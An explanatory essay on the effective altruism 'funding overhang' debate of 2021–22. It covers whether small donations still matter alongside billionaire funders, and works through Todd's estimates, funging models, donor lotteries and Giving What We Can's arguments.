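# Giving What We Can and the "funding overhang" debate over small donors in effective altruism

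## The money and the estimate behind the term "funding overhang"

Effective altruism is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and careful reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Its members give money and working time to causes such as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, and reducing the risks from advanced AI and engineered pandemics. In 2021 and 2022, they argued, mostly on a discussion site called the EA Forum, about whether an ordinary person's donations still mattered after a few billionaires had committed tens of billions of dollars to the same causes. "Funding overhang" became the usual term for having more committed money than the available people and projects could use well.

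The argument started from a rough estimate of how much money there was. People on both sides tended to conflate three questions: whether a small donation does much good, whether the donor would do more good by working on a problem than by giving money to it, and whether a movement should depend on a handful of donors. Answering one of these does not settle the others.

### The organisations and the two kinds of career

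The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 with Ord's wife, Bernadette Young. The organisation asks people to take the 10% Pledge, a public promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. By March 2022 more than 7,000 people had pledged over $2.5 billion and given more than $250 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022). Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income* now lists 11,207 pledgers and over $500 million donated.

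Many of them follow the advice of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the ones with the best evidence of cost-effectiveness, mostly in global health. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By the time it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

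The Long-Term Future Fund was tiny by comparison. Donors of any size could pay into it, and its managers made grants to reduce catastrophic risks, in keeping with longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. It spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to be able to spend $3 million to $8 million the year after, as EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) records. (EA Funds closed it in 2026 and opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place, per EA Forum's *Long-Term Future Fund*.)

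Another source of money was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken the Pledge in 2016. He and a few colleagues funded the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to longtermist projects from February 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November.

Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous example of earning to give, which means choosing a career for its pay in order to donate much of it. The alternative is direct work, which means working on the problem itself through jobs such as research, policy, grantmaking or running a charity. The idea of an overhang developed at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, where it is an ongoing question which of the two a talented graduate should choose.

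### Todd's estimate of July 2021

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made an early version of the case in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). He called a cause talent constrained if one more paid worker with the right skill would produce much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary. He thought most of the movement's causes were already talent constrained and that the imbalance would grow. Open Philanthropy might have $8 billion to give but was granting only tens of millions a year. At a 5% return, $8 billion earns $400 million a year, so the funder would have to give at least that much to stop its pot from growing. Todd knew of nothing that would soon increase the supply of researchers and managers in the same way.

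By about 2019 he wondered whether the number of people was catching up with the amount of money. The boom in technology shares and cryptocurrency changed his mind, and in July 2021 he published a new count of committed funds in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* Committed funds are wealth that its owners are expected to give to these causes, whether or not anyone can spend it now.

| Source of the money | Committed ($ billion) | Basis of the figure |
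|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's estimated $25 billion |
| FTX team | 16.5 | mostly Bankman-Fried's estimated $16.2 billion |
| GiveWell donors other than Good Ventures | 3.3 | $100 million a year, discounted at 4% |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | rough guess |
| Founders Pledge (entrepreneurs' pledges) | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
| Giving What We Can pledgers | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, 80% assumed to drop out |
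| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | guess |
| Total | 46.1 | |

Two sources made up about 85% of the total, and the thousands of people who had taken the Pledge made up about 1%. A 3% fall in the value of the FTX team's holdings would have exceeded everything Todd expected the pledgers to give. His assumption of an 80% drop-out rate may be too pessimistic. Giving What We Can predicted on its fifteenth anniversary that its members, by then more numerous, would give over $1 billion across their lifetimes. But doubling his estimate for the pledgers would raise their share to only about 2%.

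Todd put annual giving, as opposed to money held, at about $420 million, of which 60% came through Open Philanthropy, 20% from other GiveWell donors and 20% from everyone else. Donors outside Open Philanthropy, not all of them small, therefore supplied about 40% of the money charities received, a far bigger share than their place in the table would suggest. The FTX founders were giving only millions a year at this point because most of their wealth was in shares they could not easily sell.

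To estimate the number of people, Todd used a survey-based figure of about 7,400 active members, perhaps 2,600 of them highly engaged. This figure is also uncertain, since the 2019 estimate he based it on had a range of 4,700 to 10,000. He had at first misread that earlier estimate as counting only the most committed members.

Todd called the figures "extremely rough" and said the total could easily be off by $10 billion. In the Forum version of the 80,000 Hours article, he added that he had not checked them with the donors concerned. He wrote that giving of $420 million was "just over 1%" of $46.1 billion, but it is about 0.9%, and the $420 million figure dates from early 2020, before much of the boom. He valued $100 million a year forever at $3.3 billion, but at a plain 4% discount rate it is worth $2.5 billion. Reaching his figure requires a 3% rate or giving that grows by 1% a year. After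 publication, he learned that pledges through Founders Pledge stood at $5.7 billion, which by his method adds $0.6 billion to the total, more than his entire estimate for Giving What We Can.

Correcting all these small errors would not change the main finding that two fortunes dominate the total. The estimate is good evidence of how much money there was, to within a factor of perhaps two, and of how few people held it. It is much weaker evidence of how much of that money anyone could spend, and it provides no evidence of what the next donated dollar would achieve.

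### How the overhang arithmetic works

Todd estimated the funding overhang by comparing the income that the stock of money could yield with the cost of employing the movement's members. He called the inputs "semi-made-up".

If there was $10 billion available in 2015, and funders could draw 2% a year indefinitely without reducing the capital, they could spend $200 million a year. If there were also 2,500 members, and funders would employ 30% of them at $100,000 each a year, wages would come to $75 million (750 × $100,000). That would leave $125 million a year with nobody to spend it on.

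The figures for 2021 are $50 billion and 7,500 members. Subtracting $225 million in wages from $1 billion in income leaves a surplus of $775 million. Membership has tripled, while the surplus has grown sixfold. To spend the full $1 billion on salaries of $100,000, funders would need 10,000 employees. If 30% of members are employees, that would require a movement of more than 33,000 people.

The estimated surplus depends heavily on the 2% draw. Todd noted that a career-long horizon of 30 years would justify 3% or 4%, and at 4% the surplus for 2021 rises from $775 million to $1,775 million. I think it would be a bigger mistake to read the $775 million as idle cash.

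The model assumes that money is spent only on members' salaries. It leaves out bed nets, cash transfers and grants to outside academics, and real giving of $420 million a year already exceeded the model's entire wage bill. Todd described the problem more mildly than the word "overhang" suggests. He said funders could invest the surplus or hire non-members, and the loss was the especially good projects that only committed members would have started.

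His second measure was the value of members' future work. If a member's work is worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year and the average career has 20 years left, each member's remaining work is worth $1 million to $10 million, and the total for 7,400 members is $7.4 billion to $74 billion. His central guess was $20 billion, well under the nearly $50 billion of capital. But the top of the range is well above that capital, so this measure suggests an overhang without establishing one.

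Readers on the Forum asked why organisations did not pay more if money was plentiful and people were scarce. Todd guessed that doubling salaries would enlarge the pool of candidates by only about 10%. If ten staff each cost $100,000 and produce $1 million of value, the net gain is $9 million. Doubling everyone's pay to attract an eleventh raises the cost to $2.2 million and the value to $11 million, so the net gain falls to $8.8 million. His critics replied that years of complaints about unfilled jobs are what one would expect when employers hold pay down. Todd granted that a 20% rise would be worth paying if it brought in the eleventh person (the net gain would then be about $9.7 million), but he doubted that it would be enough. Nobody in the exchange had measured how candidates respond to pay, although much of the case for a lasting overhang depends on it.

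### What Todd told people to do

Todd concluded from all this that the marginal value of earning to give had fallen. He wrote for 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried's success vindicated the idea but made the next high earner less necessary. He advised people early in their careers to look hard at other options first, and those already earning to give to consider switching.

He estimated how much a new donor would have to give each year to be as valuable as one new worker. The scarce workers were grantmakers, founders and managers of large projects, and researchers who could think of new ways to spend money well. For one of them, the figure was typically more than $3 million, and often more than $10 million. For supporting staff, such as research assistants and operations specialists, it was $400,000 to $4 million. These are his own judgements about a trade that nobody makes directly, and he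 said that they varied hugely with how well a person fitted the job.

The jobs were also scarce. Todd estimated from job advertisements that there were about 240 supporting roles a year, compared with perhaps 1,000 members at the start of their careers. The value of these jobs doesn't help people who can't get one, and he accepted that earning to give remained the best option for some people. He also said donors could still back small projects that Open Philanthropy was too large to pursue, save until the overhang shrank, or support causes that were shorter of money.

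Todd's advice concerned longtermist work and "meta" work, meaning efforts to build the effective altruism movement. He saw less sign of an overhang in other causes, of which global health was the main example. When a reader pointed out that plenty of people still had malaria, he agreed that global poverty seemed the most funding constrained of the movement's causes. In another reply under the 80,000 Hours post, he said that funders had far more money than projects more cost-effective than GiveWell's existing recommendations, but that money and opportunities were roughly in balance at the level of those recommendations. He added that GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty, could ultimately absorb billions from donors willing to accept a tenth or a twentieth of that cost-effectiveness.

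Todd saw the clearest overhang in longtermist and meta work, but the largest share of pledgers' donations goes to global health. According to Giving What We Can, that share was 48% in 2025, compared with 14% for global catastrophic risks.

### The picture in spring 2022

Doubts about small donations predate the FTX Future Fund. Todd defended such gifts in November 2021, in *Despite billions of extra funding*, after hearing from people who were unsure whether theirs did any good. Three months later, in *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund promised at least $100 million in grants that year and said the total could reach $1 billion.

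In May 2022 William MacAskill, a member of the Future Fund's team, described in *EA and the current funding situation* how much the movement's funding had grown. In its early days, one of the first major donations had been $10,000 from Julia Wise, a social worker, and Ord's estimate that a new pledge was worth about $70,000 had seemed enormous. Now Bankman-Fried alone had an estimated $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it, though MacAskill warned that such wealth was volatile.

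MacAskill assumed that the movement would spend only the return on its money, which he estimated at $2 billion a year. At his 5% rate, that implies total funds of about $40 billion, no larger than Todd's estimate. At Todd's 2% rate, the same funds would yield $800 million a year, so most of the apparent abundance comes from the choice of rate. Spending was still far below the return. If the Future Fund gave $300 million that year, it would fall $1.2 billion short of the return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang.

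GiveWell was aiming to direct $1 billion a year by 2025, about half of it from Open Philanthropy. It had been funding programmes it judged at least eight times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. MacAskill wrote that even if GiveWell lowered that threshold to five times, it would have more money than funding gaps to fill. Less than a year earlier, Todd had called global health fairly balanced.

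Yet applicants still found money hard to get. Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported that the Future Fund's open call ended with 69 grants from more than 1,700 applications, or 4%. Across all its programmes, the fund had by then made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 119 were for less than $50,000 each and totalled $2 million, so a very large donor was funding some of the small projects that Todd had thought smaller donors were better placed to find.

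A high rejection rate does not refute the overhang, since many of the proposals may have been poor or outside the fund's interests. But it does show that the word could mislead someone looking for a grant. Todd had stopped using the term by July 2022, when he wrote *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*. He explained that it made it sound as though there were a correct amount of funding. He preferred to talk about whether the funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant, was going up or down.

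## What one more small donation changes: the theoretical argument

Effective altruists hold that an action has impact only if nobody else would have done the same thing anyway. Years before the boom of 2021, *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, applied this test to their own donations. GiveWell's top charities can use only a limited amount of money well, and Good Ventures and other foundations have far more than those charities need. Gabriel thought it very likely that if small donors gave less, at least one large donor would fill the gap. In that case, the same families would get the same malaria nets either way, and a small donation would mainly leave a foundation with more money.

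He could point to a recent example. GiveWell estimated in December 2014 that GiveDirectly could absorb another $25 million to $30 million over the next year, and three months later Good Ventures gave it $25 million. In June 2016, on the website of the think tank IEET, Gabriel went further and called the impact of individual gifts to recommended charities "often tiny or non-existent". He doubted that foundations would spend the money freed by small donors on anything as good, since they already struggled to spend what they had. He also thought it unfair for students to make up a shortfall that billionaires could easily cover, though that objection concerns who should pay rather than what a gift achieves.

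Budolfson and Spears put the worry into a formula, in which the good done by one more donated dollar is a product of marginal changes:

good per dollar donated = (good per unit of the charity's activity) × (activity per dollar of its budget) × (budget per dollar donated)

A charity can top the rankings on the other factors, but if the last factor is zero, the whole product is zero. They call this the "hidden zero problem". A zero here means only that the donation did nothing through that charity. If a large donor holds back $1,000 because someone else has already given it, the large donor still has that $1,000, and its value depends on what they do with it next. The argument of November 2021 was mostly about how large donors would use that money.

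### Todd's case for the small donor

In *Despite billions of extra funding*, Todd argued that donors should look at marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar, because the $46 billion total is of little use to them. Open Philanthropy expected GiveWell's margin to end up at 7 to 8 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's cash transfers, compared with about 10 times in recent years. Todd quoted an estimate that $4,250 given at the 8-times level does as much good as saving the life of a child under five. Scaling that estimate gives $3,400 at 10 times and about $4,900 at 7 times, so donors were getting less for their money than before, but not drastically less.

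He expected any further decline to be gradual, because there should be many more opportunities at 5 times than at 10. Even if only cash transfers were left to fund, he thought giving would produce about 100 times as much wellbeing as donors would get from spending the money on themselves.

Todd's main example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group at UC Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had recently given it $11 million. If a small donor adds $1,000, the centre may end up with $1,000 more, in which case the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's grant. Alternatively, Open Philanthropy may give the centre $1,000 less in its next round and have $1,000 more for its next-best longtermist grant, an effect known as funging. Todd thought some mixture of the two was likely.

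The share of a gift that displaces Open Philanthropy's money makes little difference to the good the gift does, provided that Open Philanthropy allocates its money well and spends what the gift frees up. Suppose that share is *d*, and that a marginal dollar does *v* of good at the centre and *w* in the next-best grant. The gift then does (1 − *d*)*v* + *d*·*w* of good per dollar. A funder that allocates well will have brought *v* and *w* close together, so the result is about *v* whatever *d* is.

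Carl Shulman, a researcher who consulted for Open Philanthropy, had reached the same conclusion in late 2016, in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*. He suggested that anyone who trusts Open Philanthropy's judgement more than their own should give to one of its grantees and email Open Philanthropy asking it to cut its grant by the same amount. This option sets a minimum for what a small donor can achieve per dollar.

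He also answered the concern that small donors lacked the scale to choose well by pointing to donor lotteries. In a donor lottery, people pay into a common pot, and each has a chance of deciding where all of it goes, in proportion to what they put in. Someone with $1,000 can buy a 1 in 100 chance of allocating $100,000. The expected amount they direct is still $1,000, but they only need to do serious research if they win, which cuts the expected research per dollar by 99%. In *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors*, Shulman (2014) had earlier proposed using casinos and financial derivatives for the same purpose. He and Paul Christiano ran the first proper donor lottery in early 2017, and by May 2023 Giving What We Can was running them, according to the EA Forum.

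The lottery only suits donors who care about expected good and don't mind a 99% chance of directing nothing. If scale is an advantage, small donors can buy a chance at it, so they need not do worse per dollar than large ones, but this leaves open whether large donors' marginal dollars do much good. One commenter told Shulman that he was attacking the wrong claim, since many people actually worried that Open Philanthropy's arrival had made every donor's next dollar less valuable than it used to be. That would be a reason to give less for someone weighing a donation against a holiday, but not for someone who will give a fixed sum each year regardless and just wants the best available use for it.

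Todd thought small donors could sometimes do better than large ones:

- Many political campaigns cannot accept more than $5,000 from one person, so a billionaire can't simply pay for them.
- A donor may know someone who would do excellent work with a little money, and whom no grantmaker has met.
- Very small grants are often not worth a foundation's time to investigate.
- Some employers and companies match donations. A commenter estimated that matching schemes run by Facebook and Every.org were sending about $1 million a year to charities favoured by effective altruists, money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

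Readers also proposed a more general form of leverage. Open Philanthropy had said it usually avoided supplying more than half of an organisation's budget, so a small gift might allow it to add an equal amount. Todd doubted this because Open Philanthropy now often provided two-thirds of a budget and sometimes all of it. He estimated that each dollar given would lead it to add less than one dollar.

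### The red-team reply

The next day a blogger writing as Applied Divinity Studies published a "red-team" of Todd's post, a deliberate search for its flaws. The blogger asked why a project would need a small donor's money if Open Philanthropy already funded it, and why the donor should think it was any good if Open Philanthropy didn't. Todd had said that CEPI, a $3.5 billion programme to develop vaccines against future pandemics, could take another $1 billion. The blogger asked why Open Philanthropy had not provided that money. Perhaps it was still investigating, but then a small donor would only speed up the funding.

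John Danaher, on the website of the IEET, compared this line of thought to an economist's joke that a banknote lying in the street must be an illusion, because otherwise someone would have picked it up. As Danaher noted, the reasoning works only if large foundations are trying to be effective and agree with GiveWell about which charities are best. They must also not leave gaps on purpose so that other people will give.

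The more damaging part of the red-team concerned funging. The blogger described three ways in which a large funder might operate:

| How the funder operates | What it does with a freed $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed budget: spends a set sum each year on the best grants it can find | Makes another grant, slightly less good than the last |
| Fixed bar: funds everything above a set level of cost-effectiveness | Keeps it, having already funded everything above the bar |
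| Limited time: funds every excellent project it has time to evaluate | Keeps it, since the shortage is of staff time |

Todd's account of funging works only for a funder with a fixed budget. The blogger thought it most realistic to describe the funder as limited by time, citing Todd's own statements that the community was giving away only about 1% of its capital a year and that research and grantmaking capacity had not caught up with the money. On this view, a small donor might do good by funding something Open Philanthropy had missed, but giving more to its existing grantees would achieve almost nothing.

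This is a fair reading of longtermist grants in 2021, but it fits global health less well. In a note added to *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), GiveWell explained that since 2016 Good Ventures has supported GiveWell's top charities from a budget that does not depend on the size of their funding gaps. But GiveWell was also short of places to put money while Todd and the blogger were making their argument. GiveWell (2022) recalled that at the end of 2021 it had identified about $450 million of opportunities and expected to raise more than that. This limit on research did not last, as its researchers roughly doubled the number of great opportunities they found over the following year.

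### When each donor waits for the other

The red-team also warned against settling the matter by asking funders whether they needed help, because funders may have reasons not to be fully open. The blogger illustrated this with an example from GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. Alice and Bob would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob is going to pay, her best move is to give that charity nothing and support something else, and the same is true for Bob. Each therefore gains by waiting and keeping quiet about their plans.

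GiveWell faced a case like this in 2014 with SCI, a deworming charity. It thought SCI should raise $6.3 million. A donor who wanted SCI to have more said privately that they would give $1 million. If GiveWell had fully used this information, it would have recommended $1 million less to everyone else, and the donor's gift would not have changed SCI's total. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at the midpoint, $6.8 million, so half of the donor's gift was extra money for SCI and half replaced money from other donors.

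GiveWell's answer was to announce Good Ventures' grants before most individuals gave, so that the grants could not be adjusted afterwards. In 2015 it compared three policies. Under "funging", Good Ventures would fill every gap, which would give individuals a reason to stop donating. "Matching" would reward individuals for giving but let their choices determine what Good Ventures gave. GiveWell chose "splitting", under which Good Ventures funded all the most urgent needs and, broadly, half of the other strong opportunities, whatever anyone else did. That makes the last factor in Budolfson and Spears's formula close to one, at least for that year.

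Shulman pointed out in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) that even a funder that tries not to funge may do so slowly. If an unfilled gap carries over and the large donor pays half of whatever is left the next year, $1,000 from a small donor now saves the large donor $500 later.

### Todd's answering model

Todd replied in the red-team's comments that he thought a fixed bar was the closest of the three descriptions, although the bar does move. Most large donors intend to give away a certain share of their wealth. They set today's bar by what they expect their final dollar to achieve, and they lower it when more money arrives, though this can take several years.

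His toy model shows how much value each dollar produces as total funding grows. With $10 billion, longtermist donors can fund everything in the top band and most of the next. The last two columns show where the first and second $10 billion would go.

| Band of opportunities | Value per dollar | First $10 billion | Second $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 1000 | $1 billion | none |
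| Next $10 billion | 100 | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| Next $100 billion | 10 | none | $9 billion |
| Average value per dollar | | 190 | 19 |

Suppose small donors now add $1 million between them. Their money goes into the middle band and returns 100 to 1. That is below the 190 to 1 average on the first $10 billion, but equal to the return on the large donors' last dollars. A second billionaire giving $10 billion would average only 19 to 1, because most of that money would fall into the lowest band.

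The table uses sharp steps only to keep the arithmetic simple. Todd thought returns to work on problems like AI alignment were roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion halves the value of the next dollar on a logarithmic curve, but cuts it by nine-tenths in the table.

He then spread the giving over time. Suppose a large donor with $10 billion plans to give $1 billion a year for ten years, and small donors have another $1 billion. If the small donors give $100 million a year, the total rises to $1.1 billion a year. If they give all their money in the first year, the large donor can cut its giving that year to $100 million and then give $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. The charities receive the same amounts either way, so money that a small donor frees up can go unspent for years and still do good later.

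Todd's arithmetic is sound, but his result assumes that the large donor eventually spends the $10 billion and lowers the bar for funding while doing so. If the donor keeps the bar where it was and dies without spending the freed money, a small gift that only displaces the donor's money achieves nothing. If half of the freed money is never spent, such a gift returns 50 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

### Whether large donors really lower the bar

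There was decent evidence that Tuna and Moskovitz meant to give their money away. GiveWell wrote in 2015 that they wanted to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and that the low initial budget of 5% of capital a year would rise as the staff learned more. Todd expected Moskovitz to keep giving even if the best remaining option were cash transfers. Those could absorb a lot of money, since lifting everyone above the extreme poverty line might cost $100 billion a year.

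In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was increasing its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, largely because it expected more money in future (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). This is some evidence for Todd's model, which predicts this behaviour. But it is a single case, in the cause with the most room for funding, and Coefficient Giving called it a one-off surge.

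The case is weaker for longtermist work, and a commenter under Todd's original post explained why. Research organisations spend most of their money on salaries. If one has already hired everyone it thinks worth hiring, or as many people as its managers can handle, extra money buys little, or rolls over and displaces next year's grants, and Open Philanthropy may have no comparable project to fund instead. Todd replied that there are no sharp cut-offs, since an organisation can nearly always find some use for 1% more money, and that returns should diminish smoothly across a community giving about $400 million a year. The commenter accepted this for global health but still expected a steep drop in fields like AI safety research.

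I think the commenter had the better of this exchange. Todd backed up his reply with Open Philanthropy's figure of about 7 times GiveDirectly, which comes from global health, the one area where they agreed. And he had himself estimated that large, scalable longtermist projects such as CEPI were 10 to 100 times less effective than the best longtermist opportunities then available. That is a steep drop, even if what lies at the bottom of it is still worth funding. (He thought CEPI might plausibly still beat GiveWell's recommendations.)

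Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argued that a charity's benefits often do not vary continuously with its scale. If the next useful step is a $100,000 hire, most $1,000 gifts change nothing, and an occasional one makes the hire possible. A donor who has no idea how close the charity is to its target can still value a $1,000 gift at one-hundredth of the hire in expectation, but a donor who knows the charity is far from its target cannot.

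Todd had said that Open Philanthropy passed over projects like CEPI because it expected to find opportunities 10 to 100 times better in the coming years. A commenter under the red-team objected that this was highly implausible. In global poverty, waiting can make sense, because if investments grow by 7% a year, the money for 100 bed nets today buys 107 next year, and the need for them hardly changes. But AI alignment does not become ten times easier in a few years, and if advanced AI is close, money held back may arrive too late to matter. Another commenter defended waiting. The AI safety groups that funders had vetted and trusted weren't short of money, and the others might do more harm than good, so funders were giving the field time to build capacity.

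If advanced AI is near, a gift is worth less than Todd's model implies if it only adds to Open Philanthropy's reserves, and more if it gets useful work done now that no large funder would have paid for. Jeff Kaufman similarly concluded in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that he should probably give more that year, before employees of the AI company Anthropic began donating on a large scale. His argument assumes that existing funders had not already lowered their bar for funding in anticipation. In Todd's model they would have, and the advantage of giving early would mostly disappear.

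### A small share and a high return

Some readers accepted all of Todd's reasoning and were still unhappy. One pointed out that small donors had about a tenth as much money as Good Ventures and FTX combined, so they would have to be ten times as effective per dollar to have the same impact. This reader added that if the movement needed to raise a large sum, it would not start with small donors. Another calculated that matching Bankman-Fried's $24 billion would take about 70,000 people on average earnings giving a tenth of their income, and found this encouraging because 70,000 is only the population of a large town.

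None of this contradicts Todd, because a group can supply a tenth of the money, and so about a tenth of the good, while each of its dollars does as much as anyone else's. That share matters to someone planning the movement's fundraising or wondering where most of its achievements will come from. For an individual with $1,000, the relevant comparison is with what else that money could do.

### What they agreed on

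Todd accepted most of the red-team's practical advice, as the blogger had suspected he would. Using numbers he admitted were made up, Todd guessed that earning to give for the best causes was around the 98th percentile of things a person could do for the world, and that the most valuable direct work was between the 99.5th and the 99.9th. The blogger wanted people to be more ambitious and to start new organisations instead of joining existing ones. Todd and the blogger also both told small donors to look for people they knew and trusted, and for grants too small to interest a foundation.

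They disagreed about projects that a foundation might avoid because they could be embarrassing. The blogger suggested looking for grants you would not want your parents or employer to find out about, while Todd did not think bad publicity was an important category. Shulman's 2016 post gives the blogger some support. A scandal over one grant can damage a large foundation's work in every other field it funds, so the foundation has good reason to turn down risky projects that a private donor could reasonably fund.

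## Giving What We Can's case and the testimony of charities and funders

Todd gave careers advice for a living, while most of the people who argued for small donors in 2022 raised money for charities. Giving What We Can and One for the World, which collects pledges for global health and poverty charities, ran a series of posts on the subject, starting on 17 February with Jack Lewars's *Why your EA group should promote effective giving (and how)* (2022).

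Lewars, of One for the World, thought that many local EA groups had stopped talking about donations and turned to careers advice. Only 5.5% of respondents to a survey of the movement had first heard of EA through a giving organisation. He blamed the shift partly on people hearing "EA has a funding overhang" as "EA does not need more funding". He accepted that longtermist causes had a "formidable war chest" and that it was harder to spend money on them than to raise it. But animal welfare, mental health and many of the organisations that support the movement itself were still short of money.

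He also warned against waiting for better opportunities, because people who wait often end up giving less. Donors who had pledged gave two to five times as much through Giving What We Can and EA Funds as those who had not. One for the World's median monthly donor gave 25 times as much per year as its median annual donor. These figures can't show that a pledge makes anyone more generous, since people who already plan to give a lot have more reason to sign one.

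### Townsend's argument

Eight days later, Giving What We Can researcher Michael Townsend took on the harder task of defending longtermist giving in *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* (2022). He started from global health, where GiveWell's estimates imply that saving a life costs about $5,000. He compared this with what most donors would otherwise do with the money, such as renovating a kitchen, ordering more takeaways or renting in a nicer neighbourhood. He thought it a mistake to compare a donation with a career unless the donor has to choose between them.

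This step is sound because Todd's estimates of what a good grantmaker is worth don't affect the choice between a gift and a purchase. Townsend's figure does depend on GiveWell being roughly right and on funging (other funders giving less in response) not cancelling out the gift, which he tentatively thought it would not.

Townsend then argued that longtermists could do at least as well by their own standards. The simplest way is to give to the same malaria charities. The gift saves the same life, and if the donor also expects good long-run effects, it does even more good by the donor's standards. The philosopher Hilary Greaves had shown how much depends on that expectation. For a longtermist, the distant effects of a larger population matter more than the life saved, so whether the gift does good at all depends on guesses that further research could overturn. Townsend admitted this, but he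 was personally comfortable guessing that good things tend to have good consequences.

For readers who were not, he suggested climate change. Founders Pledge had estimated in 2018 that the Clean Air Task Force, a climate charity, had saved a life for about every $5,600. Townsend suspected that this overstated the near-term benefits. But he thought that counting the lower chance of extreme warming, and of the conflicts it might cause, would bring the cost per life under $5,000. He expected even better value from the Long-Term Future Fund, groups that Open Philanthropy had already vetted, and a Founders Pledge fund that invests money for later use.

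To reject Townsend's conclusion, a reader had to reject every one of these options, and he thought the reasons for doing so were "quite uncorrelated". They overlap more than he allowed, because from a longtermist point of view, nearly all the options clear the $5,000 mark only if someone can tell whether their distant effects will be good or bad. Doubting that anyone can tell is a reason to reject nearly all of them. But a reader with that doubt probably isn't a strong longtermist, and can still choose the malaria charities at $5,000 a life, which don't require a long-range forecast.

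Townsend's most striking figure was a cost of 50 cents per life saved. A Forum user had asked what price the movement should accept for a 0.01% cut in existential risk, and the answers suggested opportunities costing from $10 million to several billion dollars. Townsend used $5 billion as a cautious figure. He took a cautious estimate of the number of future lives at stake, 10^14 (a hundred trillion), from a paper by Greaves and MacAskill. A 0.01% reduction would then save 10^10 lives in expectation, so $5 billion works out to 50 cents per life.

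The table repeats his calculation with a lower cost, and with only the roughly 8 billion people alive today.

| Cost of a 0.01% reduction in risk | Cost per life, counting 10^14 future lives | Cost per life, counting people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.001 | $12.50 |
| $5 billion | $0.50 | $6,250 |

If reducing the risk costs $5 billion, the spending does slightly worse than malaria nets unless future lives are counted. If it costs $10 million, even someone who cares only about people now living should prefer to reduce the risk. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the actual cost, which nobody had measured. The Forum question was about willingness to pay, and someone who believes that 10^14 lives are at stake will be willing to pay a lot whatever the work costs. Townsend described the answers as a gauge of a few people's "gut feeling", and the 50 cents reflects how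 large the stakes are for a longtermist more than what a $1,000 donation would buy.

### What Townsend conceded

Townsend agreed with Todd that someone well suited to high-impact direct work would probably do more good there than by earning to give, and he said that Giving What We Can's leadership thought so too. He did not claim that people had undervalued earning to give. If anything, he understated the advantage of direct work, because he quoted $400,000 to $4 million a year as Todd's valuation of people in leadership roles, when Todd had given that range for supporting staff and higher figures for leaders.

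This concession created a problem for an organisation that recruits people through donations. Several people had told Townsend that new donors might feel tricked if they joined because they had heard that their gifts could do an incredible amount of good, then discovered that committed longtermists considered those gifts trivial.

He answered that the original promise was true, because the gifts do a great deal of good compared with spending the money on oneself. He added that Giving What We Can also sent people to 80,000 Hours and told them when direct work might be better, and that for many people donating was the best thing they could do. Before joining the organisation, he was heavily involved in building the movement and used to tell newcomers that their careers mattered most. In what he called a cartoon version of these conversations, an architecture student and a pharmacist friend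 ask what they should do. He would then try awkwardly to change people's career plans, and he thought he had never succeeded.

His answer is sound only if the organisation makes the comparison clear from the start. Telling recruits "you can save a life for $5,000" is defensible. But if the organisation tells them that donating is the best way to help, the few who could have done the scarce jobs may later have a fair complaint.

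### Signals, recruits and independent supporters

Some arguments for small donors would hold even if their money achieved little. Todd had already argued that donations are a hard-to-fake sign that the movement is serious about doing good, and that giving helps donors stay committed. In March 2022, Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2022 strategy and how you can help (and we're hiring!)* added that effective altruism could now look to an outsider like a movement of billionaires with odd project ideas, and that thousands of ordinary people giving a tenth of their income would make a better impression. Members also trusted one another partly because hardly anyone had joined for the money, and the organisation worried that this might change as funding grew.

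A donation is a costly signal because the donor gives something up, but a pledge costs nothing until it is paid. Todd's estimate of committed funds assumed that 80% of pledged money would never arrive. Giving What We Can illustrated the influence a pledge could have by pointing out that Bankman-Fried was the 1,906th person to take its pledge.

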